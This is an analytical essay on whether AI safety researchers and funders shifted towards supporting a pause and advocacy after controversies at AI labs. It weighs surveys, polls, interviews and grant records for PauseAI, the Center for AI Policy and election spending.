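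It is unknown whether opinion moved, because no comparable earlier survey exists. The organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run EA organisations, surveyed AI safety experts in 2023, but they asked mainly about talent, infrastructure and relations with effective altruism. Only 19 of the 54 experts they approached replied. The best evidence from before ChatGPT's effects were clear is Katja Grace's impression, in late 2022, that people in her part of the community treated slowing AI as almost taboo. If the same was true of the wider field, opinion changed a good deal over the next sixteen months. Those months included the release of GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause and the EA Forum's pause debate, as well as OpenAI's board crisis.

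The statement in AE Studio's survey also combined two policies, so someone who wanted the labs to work at a quarter of their current speed would give the same answer as someone who wanted them to stop. The statement did not mention whether other countries or companies would slow down too, although much of the disagreement about a pause depends on that. When a reader raised the first problem, Cameron Berg replied for AE Studio and accepted that the wording was too vague for anyone interested specifically in a full pause. He said the company had wanted to know whether researchers found the rapid pace of progress acceptable. The result is better evidence of discontent with that pace than of support for a moratorium.

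Another reader, who had given up on the survey after finding it long and badly phrased, doubted that the respondents were typical. The reader argued that people who finished it were probably more junior and valued their time less. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research or METR, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an organisation. These figures show that most respondents were practitioners, but practitioners who ignored the survey might have answered differently.

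AE Studio's survey also asked people to predict their colleagues' answers, and they were often wrong. Alignment researchers, for example, expected their peers to regard safety research and progress in AI's abilities as incompatible, when most did not. In a parallel survey, effective altruists greatly overestimated how promising other effective altruists found work on AI risk. One member's impression of the community, such as Grace's, is therefore not enough to show that everyone has lost patience with the labs.

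### Two forum polls in August 2025

More than a year later, two informal polls covered a pause in much greater detail. Both used the same list of 21 policies, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. They were meant to settle an argument, since people at each extreme had been accusing the community of belonging to the other.

*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* let LessWrong readers agree or disagree with each of several AI policies separately, and about 30 people voted. An immediate worldwide pause had the strongest support. Voters also strongly favoured making progress very slow through heavy regulation, pausing after a major disaster, and pausing if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Shutting AI down for decades had only moderate support. Almost nobody wanted one country to pause alone, and voters strongly opposed the option of never building AGI.

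The difference in support between a global and a unilateral pause fits the old argument that stopping alone would let competitors take the lead. These voters were willing to stop only if everyone did. A person with this view could support a treaty and oppose a campaign for Anthropic or the United States to stop first, so someone's support for a pause is little help in predicting which campaigns they would join.

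*Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) reported the results of the EA Forum's version, in which each voter chose one point on a line from the first policy to the last. Of 39 voters, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred. Another 31% preferred other regulation, a category that included SB 1047. Neutrality and speeding up a safer American lab each received 5%.

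Some people's opinions did not fit well on a single scale. One voter, who had chosen moderate regulation, realised afterwards that he would also support several of the conditional pauses further along. Another would accept anything from SB 1047 to limiting AI access to a few people, but disliked going beyond a ban on training above a certain size because that began to feel authoritarian. Denkenberger warned that some voters had probably averaged several positions, and that the tiny sample could be badly biased.

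Both polls also asked what individuals could acceptably do, and voters were much friendlier to the labs on this question. LessWrong voters thought it acceptable to do safety work even at a less safe lab, and to pay for AI products, but not to invest in AI companies. Of the 27 people who answered this part on the EA Forum, between 67% and 74% accepted working at a lab in some role, depending on how one counts votes that fell between two options. About half of those accepted work on making models more capable.

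Denkenberger noted that this question was about what is permissible, while the policy question was about what would be best. The two sets of answers are compatible, since a voter may think the world should stop building powerful AI and still see nothing wrong with a friend doing safety research at OpenAI. Voters' acceptance of safety jobs suggests that part of the cooperative strategy still had broad support after the exit agreements and the loss of the Superalignment team. It doesn't show how much these voters trusted the companies, since people may take such jobs because they distrust the managers.

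### Leaders at a private meeting in February 2026

The clearest sign of support for advocacy comes from a survey of attendees before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The survey covered risks, timelines and spending, and 59 attendees agreed to have their answers published. They could name up to three fields that most deserved significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by about 15% of the 58 people who answered the question.

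The leaders were choosing where extra resources would do the most good, so a well-supported field like technical research could score badly even if everyone valued it. "Advocacy" can include a lawyer explaining a bill to a legislator as well as public campaigning, and "corporate advocacy" can cover friendly persuasion as well as hostile campaigns. A pause was not a separate option among the risks that attendees ranked, and one of them complained that it should have been.

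In memos written for the summit, attendees widely agreed that voluntary safety commitments needed stronger governance, independent oversight and systematic transparency. This comes close to saying that they distrusted the labs' promises, although the organisers were summarising the memos rather than counting votes. The survey took place in the same month Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so it is unclear how many respondents knew about that decision.

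Critics on the EA Forum thought the organisers had no basis for presenting the results as the opinion of AI safety leaders in general. One wrote that the guests came mainly from one cluster of like-minded people, which he guessed was responsible for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also thought the process was circular, because influential members of that cluster wrote memos, the organisers told the guests to read them, and the guests then agreed with them in a survey. An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain beliefs, but thought many guests had answered the survey before they read the memos. He also pointed out that the guests' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent.

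Another critic said a fair sample should include groups such as PauseAI, academic machine learning researchers, people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and people close to Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about half of the groups on the critic's list had been decently represented. More guests from PauseAI would probably have raised the score for advocacy, while more academics or Anthropic staff might have lowered it. The result is still notable because the guests came largely from the part of the community that had built the cooperative strategy.

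### How precise the numbers are

Even random samples of the same group produce slightly different results. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. About 95% of random samples will produce a result within this margin of the true share. For 60% of 125 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/125), or about nine percentage points.

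| Result | People | Share | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or dramatically slow AI (AE Studio) | about 125 | 60% | ±9 points | 51–69% |
| Never build AGI, or pause now (Denkenberger) | 39 | 39% | ±15 points | 24–54% |
| Acceptable to work at a lab (Denkenberger) | 27 | about 70% | ±17 points | 53–87% |
| Technical research in top three (summit survey) | 58 | 15% | ±9 points | 6–24% |

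The first result is a majority throughout its range, but barely so at the low end. The second could be anywhere from a quarter to slightly more than half of the EA Forum's users.

These margins are too narrow because none of the samples was random. People chose whether to take part, and their reasons may be related to their opinions. A larger sample would not correct this bias. If researchers who supported a pause or slowdown had been twice as likely as opponents to complete AE Studio's survey, real support of 43% would have produced the reported 60%. If opponents had been twice as likely, real support would have been 75%.

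Selection bias was probably worse in the forum polls than in AE Studio's survey, because a poll about whether to slow AI attracts people who care about that question. AE Studio presented its survey as a study of the field's views and general characteristics, and most of it had nothing to do with a pause. The forum voters were also not necessarily influential. A critic of the EA Forum result pointed out that the voters included no large donors and nobody representing Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours or the Centre for Effective Altruism.

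Surveys of AI researchers in general are much bigger. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 of them. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that in 2023 about 35% wanted slower progress, about 35% wanted it faster and 27% were content with the current speed. Three times as many wanted "much faster" progress (15.6%) as wanted "much slower". That survey drew its respondents from conferences where they had published, but no similar list exists for the AI safety community. Even so, the figures suggest that alignment researchers were unusually keen to slow down, and that surveys of the whole AI profession are a poor guide to the safety community's opinion.

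### Why the polls do not form a trend

In early 2024 about 60% wanted to pause or slow AI dramatically, and in August 2025 39% wanted a pause now or no AGI at all. If read as a trend, these results would show a large fall in support, which would be surprising because the labs were giving the community more reasons to distrust them over that period.

The fall is almost certainly an illusion. If one adds the EA Forum voters who wanted a pause after some future event, the 2025 figure becomes about 60%, the same as in 2024. Some of the voters whom Denkenberger counted as wanting other regulation may also have wanted very slow progress, and they could have agreed with AE Studio's statement too. Opinion therefore fell, stayed level or rose, depending on which answers one counts. The figures also describe different groups, since AE Studio's covers working alignment researchers and the 2025 figure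 covers anyone on the EA Forum who chose to vote. The summit survey covered a third group and used a different kind of question, about spending.

To detect a real change, someone would have to repeat AE Studio's question with the same wording and recruitment. Even then, with 125 people in each survey, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 12 percentage points. Most shifts one could reasonably expect from a single scandal are smaller than that and would be hard to detect.

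Recent polling has focused on other subjects. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) invited EA Forum users to answer questions already put to a panel of 14 researchers, including Scott Alexander and David Manheim. The statements that readers discussed were about topics such as benchmarks, animal suffering and whether AI can be conscious, and none was about trust in the labs, a pause or protest.

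The comments on those polls also show how much wording matters. One reader said he could strongly disagree or strongly agree, or land anywhere between, depending on how he interpreted the terms. Another changed an answer considerably after learning what the question meant. "Pause" could cause similar confusion, since people use it for anything from a six-month stop at one lab to a worldwide halt lasting decades.

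*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests asking lab researchers under what conditions they would stop work, as a first step towards a pledge to walk out together. Surveys have already established that many researchers worry about safety, but the number who would give up their jobs or salaries over it would matter more to a lab.

### What people said in interviews and in public

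Interviews show distrust more clearly than the polls do, though they cover very few people. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 safety experts, among other things, what mistakes their community had made. Five thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, because competition between them might hasten AGI and encourage carelessness. Three said the community was too cosy with these companies. Adam Gleave, one of the experts, wanted more voices independent of corporate interests and more willingness to criticise labs that did too little for safety.

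The same experts were less enthusiastic about campaigning for a pause. Three thought it was a bad idea and one supported it. But three said the community had underestimated what public outreach and legislation could achieve. Four thought some people in the movement pushed views that were too extreme or strange. Another criticism was that PauseAI could put people off if it focused more on protest.

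The interviewer raised these subjects only through an open question, so each number is a minimum. Fourteen people did not say that the community was too cosy with the labs, but some might have agreed if asked. The interviews began before the board crisis and ended after it, and no one gave a second interview, so they cannot show whether the crisis changed anyone's mind. They do show that serious distrust of the labs, doubts about pause campaigns and interest in public outreach existed by early 2024.

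A few people have linked a change in their own opinion to a particular controversy. Barnes and Raemon did so when they argued about OpenAI's job adverts, while Daniel Kokotajlo lost trust in the company more gradually. All three were talking about whether OpenAI could be trusted, and none said that a controversy had persuaded them to support protest.

Others moved towards the labs. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is by someone who joined the funder full-time in 2019 to work on its research into transformative AI and later left for Anthropic. One person's career is weak evidence about a community, but people who change jobs in this direction are easy to overlook in an account based only on resignations and complaints.

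The only available measure of sympathy with protesters is turnout. PauseAI's demonstration outside Google DeepMind in June 2025 attracted dozens of people. By 2026, PauseAI had reported 300 participants at a protest in London, its largest so far. That is growth from a low base, but it is unclear how many of the 300 worked on AI safety. Turnout also excludes people who approve of a protest but stay at home.

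### Other reasons for opinion to change

The controversies happened while AI was improving quickly, and faster progress can make people want a pause even if every lab keeps its promises. The LessWrong voters strongly supported a pause if AI greatly sped up AI research, for example tenfold. Someone who held that view in 2025 might demand a pause in 2027 without having changed their mind, because that condition had been met. In the summit survey, attendees who thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

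If the labs' misconduct changed people's minds, they should have turned mainly against the company responsible, soon after the news came out. If faster progress did, they should have become more supportive of a pause, whichever company was in the headlines. The reactions of Barnes and Raemon fit the first pattern, since both acted within weeks of the revelations and were much harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic. The AE Studio result fits the second better, because most of the controversies had not yet happened by then. On this evidence, the controversies did more to reduce trust in particular labs than to create support for a pause.

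Politics also changed. By early 2026 California had passed SB 53, the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, and a campaign group with more than $100 million was opposing strict state rules. A leader who trusted the labs as much as in 2022 could therefore decide that advocacy had become more worthwhile, or that opponents of strict rules had to be answered. Some of the summit's guests were also worried about governments. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. That worry is a reason to fund policy work, and it has little to do with whether OpenAI kept its word.

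Newcomers can change a field's average opinion even if nobody changes their mind. Roughly 60% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed had been involved for less than two years, so most had arrived in 2022 or later, when public interest in AI was rising fast. Suppose that 40% of a field's established members support a pause and 70% of an equally large group of newcomers do. Overall support would rise from 40% to 55%. In a field growing this quickly, surveys need to follow the same people over time to show whether individuals have changed their minds.

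People also take their opinions from those around them. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a pause campaigner bitterly predicted that effective altruists would change their minds when the idea of a pause became more popular, not because they had lost an argument. Taking part in campaigns can change people's views too. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a conference where participants met officials to argue their case and held a protest. The writer left more optimistic and more willing to support and join similar efforts, though anyone who attends a conference for pause campaigners is probably sympathetic already.

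## Did funders move money towards activists and public campaigns?

Since 2023, AI safety funders have moved money towards lobbying and elections much more than towards protest. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American candidates in the 2026 election cycle. In summer 2026, PauseAI said it had run its international network on less than $600,000 since 2023 and had only enough money to last until October.

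### What the pause groups live on

According to PauseAI's funding page, the network had received about €715,000 by late 2025. About €423,000 of this, or 59%, came from the Future of Life Institute in 2025. PauseAI advertised four paid jobs when it announced the institute's support. The total is larger than the figure in the 2026 appeal, probably because that figure covers money spent rather than money received.

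Depending on one donor for most of its income left PauseAI exposed. In its appeal, PauseAI asked for enough money to hire a fundraiser, so that it would be "never again one grant away from closing". It set out three budgets:

- $300,000 a year would keep the executive team and two conferences going.
- About $1 million would add regional organisers, a policy director and more support for national chapters.
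- About $3.5 million would also pay for public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, and for PauseAI's first advertising campaigns.

PauseAI's French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, while the British chapter relied on the international organisation for support. That support could last only until the end of June 2026, according to a passage from *One year of PauseAI UK* quoted by a reader. PauseAI UK said in a separate appeal that it had about three months' money left even at its lowest level of spending.

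PauseAI US raises its own funds. Around the end of 2025, its director, Holly Elmore, said its yearly budget was $440,000, which paid for a staff of three. She wanted to raise $1 million in 2026 to build reserves and hire more staff. She said its many backers included the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money. She thought this mix was healthier than relying on one or two funders, as she believed most effective altruist charities did.

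A year earlier, in November 2024, her group, PauseAI US, had only enough money to last until the end of the year, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had made it some small early grants but then gave it nothing in the main round. Besides funding for protests, the group was seeking donors to put a version of SB 1047 with strict liability on the 2026 ballot, and it offered to act as a plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a later grant of $200,000, which would cover about five and a half months of the group's $440,000 budget.

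Research groups receive far larger sums than activist groups. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety work. In *Our funding*, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and does not campaign, lists $22.7 million from the same funder in October 2026 alone.

| Recipient | Money | Main work |
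|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026 | Protests, petitions, volunteer lobbying |
| PauseAI US | $440,000 a year | Protests, volunteer lobbying |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million in one grant | Research on AI trends |
| Redwood Research | $36 million in one grant | Technical safety research |
| Candidates who favour regulation | $48 million in the 2026 cycle | Elections |

The grant to Redwood alone would fund PauseAI US at its current size for about 80 years. Equal budgets would not make sense, because technical research needs specialists and computing power and so costs more than protest. But the gap is so wide that PauseAI could have tripled in size without a noticeable loss to technical research.

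In the February 2026 summit survey, leaders put advocacy far above technical research, but the two large grants made public later that year both went to research. Leaders who attend a summit do not necessarily control a budget, and funders may have arranged the grants long before the survey.

### Three researchers for every advocate

The best-known complaint about this imbalance came from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington. He counted full-time posts in US AI governance, rather than dollars, and found about three in academic-style research for every one in advocacy. One of his former employees thought five to one was more realistic.

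The ratio of researchers to advocates depends on what counts as advocacy. The former employee, for example, counted a policy report as advocacy if the organisation that produced it also delivered it to legislators. In a hypothetical field with 60 researchers and 20 advocates, the ratio is three to one. If 10 of the researchers write reports that colleagues take to Congress, counting them as advocates lowers the ratio to 50 to 30, or less than two to one.

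Green-Lowe thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that a few researchers can make many advocates more effective by giving them good proposals, but that even the best proposal won't pass without people to promote it. He described many existing ideas as "orphaned" because nobody was turning them into legal text or looking for a legislator to sponsor them, and he thought more research would only add to their number.

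Advocacy looks even smaller when measured in money. In 2025 the same former employee went through funders' public lists and found that less than 2% of grants for AI safety went to direct lobbying. Some funders do not publish political grants, so he was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. His best guesses were $800 million a year for all AI safety work and $20 million for advocacy, or 2.5% of the total.

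He also thought total spending could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Combining the two ranges gives $4 million to $300 million, so the $20 million estimate is very rough. It also excludes public education that does not advocate a particular law. Even so, almost any figure in that range is many times what the two pause organisations spend.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

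The Center for AI Policy shut down in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Its closure is useful evidence of what funders would support, because the center was far less radical than PauseAI. It worked mainly through meetings with congressional staff, and Green-Lowe wrote that it wanted the government to be able to impose a pause if necessary but was not asking for one.

The centre did ask for strict law. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and created a small government office to check the audits, with the power to block a system if its audit was inadequate. The bill also covered liability for catastrophes, monitoring of large data centres and emergency powers. The centre published it in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans, giving private auditors a bigger role and officials a smaller one.

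In under two years, the centre's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. They tried to meet most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers for half an hour about once a quarter. Green-Lowe estimated that an ordinary staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and many had never heard that it might cause a catastrophe. The centre also ran panels on subjects that already interested Congress, such as AI and music, to meet new staffers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to the Capitol to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI.

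Its results are harder to judge. Three congressional offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, including more power for a safety office, but none of those bills passed. It endorsed about a dozen other bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed in support of one of them, a $5 million measure to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. Green-Lowe took this as a sign of how few safety advocates were paying attention to Congress. When asked whether the work had made a difference, the former employee said "we don't really know".

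In spring 2025 Green-Lowe appealed to the public, saying that traditional donors had turned the centre down and it would close unless it raised new money within 30 days. The former employee later listed three possible causes in a post-mortem but did not say how much each mattered.

The first was the centre's own mistakes. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and most left soon after the first professionals arrived. It then hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. It also lacked technical expertise, and staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission. While writing the post-mortem, the author talked to people who knew the funders, and came to think these problems had mattered more than he first believed.

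The second was that funders demanded more from advocacy than from research. He had first thought they opposed advocacy altogether, but decided this was too strong because most had funded at least a little of it. He knew of no funder that had rejected the centre without looking at its work.

The third was that funders were used to research. Green-Lowe counted four people with an academic background for every political advocate on their grant-making teams. He also checked the careers of AI safety staff at five large funders and found nobody who had awarded grants at a conventional foundation. Before joining the centre, he had spent five years helping counties distribute money for homelessness services, using published scoring sheets that showed applicants what would earn points. Safety funders gave him nothing similar. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy thought the centre should have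 been able to edit for $2 million, and said he might have refused the job if he had known in 2023 what the funders expected.

Green-Lowe's complaint about missing criteria is fair, but a scoring sheet would not have solved the main problem, which is that a lobbying group's progress is hard to measure. A charity that houses people can count them, but a lobbying group scored on meetings will hold more of them whether or not they bring a law closer. Green-Lowe recognised that funders of AI governance get very little feedback, because the disaster they hope to prevent either happens or doesn't. He wanted them to choose imperfect measures openly so that others could criticise their choices.

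Both men were defending an organisation they had worked for, so their account of the funders calls for some caution. Among similar groups, Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, won a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute, and Americans for Responsible Innovation built the biggest advocacy team in the field with help from Open Philanthropy. Lobbying money was available in 2025, but a group with a troubled record and an ambitious bill could not raise enough.

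### Why funders were cautious

American tax law explains part of the caution. Donations to an ordinary charity, known as a 501(c)(3), are tax-deductible, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation, such as the Center for AI Policy, can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Foundations, workplace matching schemes and the accounts through which many rich people donate often cannot give to such groups. According to the post-mortem, about 38% of American giving is closed to them.

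Funders' policies differed within those limits. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, excluded 501(c)(4) groups from its recommendations on AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller safety funder, did not appear to have supported any. The public record of three larger funders up to mid-2026 shows a further difference between lobbying and protest:

| Funder | Lobbying groups | Pause campaigners |
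|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Turned Elmore down in 2023, by her account |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Center for AI Policy, Encode and others | PauseAI US |
| Future of Life Institute | Its own lobbying arm, and Encode | PauseAI and PauseAI US |

Funders were also wary of campaigns because they could backfire. A failed research grant usually just wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into one party's cause or help pass a bad law that Congress then leaves in place for decades. The Center for AI Policy tried to reduce the risk of partisanship by working with offices from both parties. Its former employee accepted that the danger justified a higher bar for campaigns than for research, but thought funders had set it too high, because politicians were going to fight over AI with or without safety groups.

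Some funders also worried that a weak advocate would use up the little time a legislator had for the subject. He thought this less likely. Congressman Bill Foster came to the centre's demonstration day and later attended other AI safety events, so the first invitation may have increased Foster's interest.

There was little evidence that lobbying works, or that it doesn't. The former employee reviewed studies of citizens who contact their legislators and found that most of the studies were poor, though there were some signs of a modest effect. A funder could reasonably wait for better evidence or pay for an experiment to produce it. A shortage of people may also have been a bottleneck, since most AI safety advocates had more than ten years' experience and the field had no fellowship to train new ones. Open Philanthropy appeared willing to consider applications to start a training programme.

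Some donors were less cautious. *Where I am donating in 2024* lists PauseAI US and the Center for AI Policy among one individual donor's five best candidates. In that year's donation election, in which EA Forum users vote on how to divide a prize fund, PauseAI US ranked well but narrowly missed receiving a share. Elmore said a few readers gave to it separately because of the discussion. Small donors who expect no tax deduction and answer to no board can take risks that a foundation avoids.

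### Elmore's charge against Open Philanthropy

Elmore has a harsher explanation. Before campaigning for a pause, she spent a decade organising effective altruists and worked for Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement. She alleges that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She says she later realised that its staff had lied to her because they served Anthropic's interests. She thinks many effective altruists then copied the funder's attitude.

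The ties she points to are real. Holden Karnofsky, long one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, is married to Anthropic's president. In 2026 Curi still described Coefficient Giving as closely tied to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. A funder with such ties might well find it hard to pay for a campaign to stop Anthropic's work.

They do not prove Elmore's claim about motive. In the post where she made it, she did not quote the funder's reasons, so readers cannot judge whether they were nonsense. Karnofsky was also helping labs adopt voluntary safety policies that year, and someone who believed in that plan had reason to avoid antagonising the labs even without a personal interest in one of them.

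The Center for AI Policy's former employee doubted that profit was influencing the funders and thought some of them simply had more faith that the companies could be responsible. Another EA Forum member, who first raised the suspicion about money, agreed that Open Philanthropy's leaders were sincere but argued that this did not rule out the influence of money. A newspaper owner can get friendly coverage without giving orders, by hiring journalists who already share the owner's outlook. A funder could similarly end up with staff who trust the labs.

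Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's fortune depends heavily on AI, as does that of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of the money Coefficient Giving distributes. Yet Tallinn's fund supported both the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI US. Comparing the two funders is a rough test, but it indicates that a stake in the industry does not by itself stop a donor from funding its critics. Personal relationships may still matter, which this comparison does not test.

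Coefficient Giving's other grants don't settle the question either. Redwood Research, which it funds generously, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so the funder is willing to pay for scrutiny of a lab. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so a large grant to a group campaigning against Anthropic would be much stronger evidence against Elmore.

She eventually gave up trying to persuade effective altruists. She also stayed out of the 2025 donation election, mainly because her father was dying. Several readers who were open to her argument told her that her tone was driving them away, while others admired her for it. One thought her bluntness would attract people who still cared about AI risk but had tired of the movement's habits, and such people might give money or time without asking what Coefficient Giving thought.

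### Election money in 2026

The large increase in political spending came partly from new donors. Curi's total of $48 million included gifts from individual researchers, such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI. It also covered Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that had raised $11.7 million across its super PAC and 501(c)(4). Charitable foundations cannot legally give to candidates' campaigns, so this money was never likely to come through the funders that had disappointed Green-Lowe.

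Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruist community, decided to donate after seeing Leading the Future, the AI industry's network of super PACs, raise money and support candidates. He remembered how cryptocurrency companies had influenced politicians in 2024 and did not want AI companies to do the same. Other donors also told Curi they mainly feared that industry spending would frighten candidates into silence.

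The donors' motive connects their money only loosely to the labs' conduct. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund Leading the Future, so a donor who gave in response was reacting to what a lab leader had done. But none of the donors Curi described mentioned the board crisis, the exit agreements or broken safety commitments. They seem to have been responding more to a well-funded opponent than to those earlier controversies.

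By October, the opposing group, Leading the Future, was having trouble raising money. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. However, the group still had more than $31 million at the end of June and was supporting candidates from both parties.

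Guardrails Alliance soon faced the partisan trouble that had worried funders. Its director urged Democrats to use AI as a political issue because she thought Republican leaders were at odds with public opinion on it. The group also opposed some sitting Democrats, and others in the party complained that this could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

Little of this money reached grassroots groups. Vael Gates (2026) wrote on 25 November, in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, that both charities and lobbying organisations of this kind were still "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates had founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, so was not a neutral observer. Gates also thought the shortage of money discouraged ambitious projects, because people feared their groups would close. It is unclear whether PauseAI found a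 new donor before its October deadline.

### Donors with Anthropic shares

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could greatly change these budgets. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. One ten-thousandth of that pledge would cover PauseAI's $1 million annual budget for eleven years. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into its own fund.

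The money has not arrived yet, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value depends on the share price. The company will also match employees' gifts, in some cases three to one. The donors have not said how much they will spend on AI, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare.

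Anthropic employees who give to AI safety will face a conflict of interest if a pause campaign asks them for help. If the campaign succeeded, it would probably lower the value of Anthropic's shares, leaving these donors less to give to other causes. They might still give if they worry more about extinction than about their wealth, and those who think the company should slow down could use their shares to press for it. But a law that binds every lab equally would threaten Anthropic less than a protest outside its office, so wealthy staff have a financial reason to prefer lobbying to protests.

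Even donors without such doubts could become less dependable. Chen asked what would happen to AI safety work if the leading labs lost 80% of their value within two years, and one commenter thought the chance of this was above 10%. Safety groups would lose income from several funders at once, although another commenter thought they might need less money, since a crash would probably slow AI down.

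The Future of Life Institute is better protected. According to its *Finances* page, it refuses donations from the largest technology companies and has an endowment from a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That independence helps explain why it could become the largest backer of PauseAI, the best-known protest network, but it also means that PauseAI's future has depended mainly on one institute's decisions.

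## Why did many who lost trust in the labs still not back protest?

Activists often treat distrust of the labs as reason enough to call for outside pressure. One argued on the EA Forum in 2024 that OpenAI had recruited researchers by promising safe AGI and then pushed out its safety staff, so nobody could still claim to be improving the company from inside, and pressure had to come from outside. Many people who shared this opinion of OpenAI never joined a demonstration. Those who explained why publicly mostly doubted that protest would work, or feared that it would damage other efforts that might.

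No survey shows how common each of these doubts was. Some people probably stayed away for simpler reasons, such as a dislike of crowds or a job that depended on a lab's goodwill.

### The missing step

Losing trust in a lab lowers the value of working with it but does little to raise the value of protesting. Suppose someone once scored safety work inside a lab at 10, a legal complaint at 5, and a protest at anything from −3 to 6, where a negative score means harm. After a scandal, they cut the score for inside work to 2. The legal complaint now looks best, and the protest is as uncertain as before. To put protest first, they would need evidence about how voters, officials and companies react to protests.

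A scandal can help a protest a little by giving it a grievance that outsiders understand, as Google's late safety report did for PauseAI. But it helps lawyers and lobbyists in the same way. The activist on the EA Forum recommended explaining worries in public, demonstrating a model's failures, briefing officials, suing OpenAI or complaining to state attorneys general, and donating to advocacy groups, but did not list street protests.

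### Would a campaign look like a grab for power?

Richard Ngo, who had warned safety advocates about contests for power, argued more broadly while working at OpenAI that the safety community is "structurally power-seeking" (*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, 2024). He meant that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and prefers to hire people who share its worries. Ngo did not think its members were selfish, but he pointed out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are.

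He argued that societies defend themselves against groups that seem to be gathering power, even groups with good arguments. The safety community had already met some of this resistance in criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial news stories and a rival movement for open-source AI. He expected the backlash to worsen as more people realised that control of AI was worth fighting over, because some of them would be extremely good at winning such fights.

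A mass campaign with a few rich backers could easily look like another bid for power. But Ngo's argument counts at least as much against the cooperative strategy, which relied on board seats and private access to lab leaders. He recommended work that informs the public or keeps power from concentrating, which is close to what Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had proposed in 2023. So his essay is a better argument against secretive or domineering campaigns than against public campaigning in general.

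A later commenter thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to keep a prominent issue out of party politics. The commenter argued that under the American electoral system, AI safety will divide the parties as it attracts more attention, so advocates have to weigh attention against polarisation. If so, staying quiet only postpones the division, though that could still be worthwhile for someone who hopes to pass a bipartisan law first.

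### Would a movement keep to its message?

The most detailed case against a mass movement is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. He predicted that technical arguments about losing control of AI would attract few people, so organisers would have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. Members who joined because of those fears might then steer the movement towards those issues.

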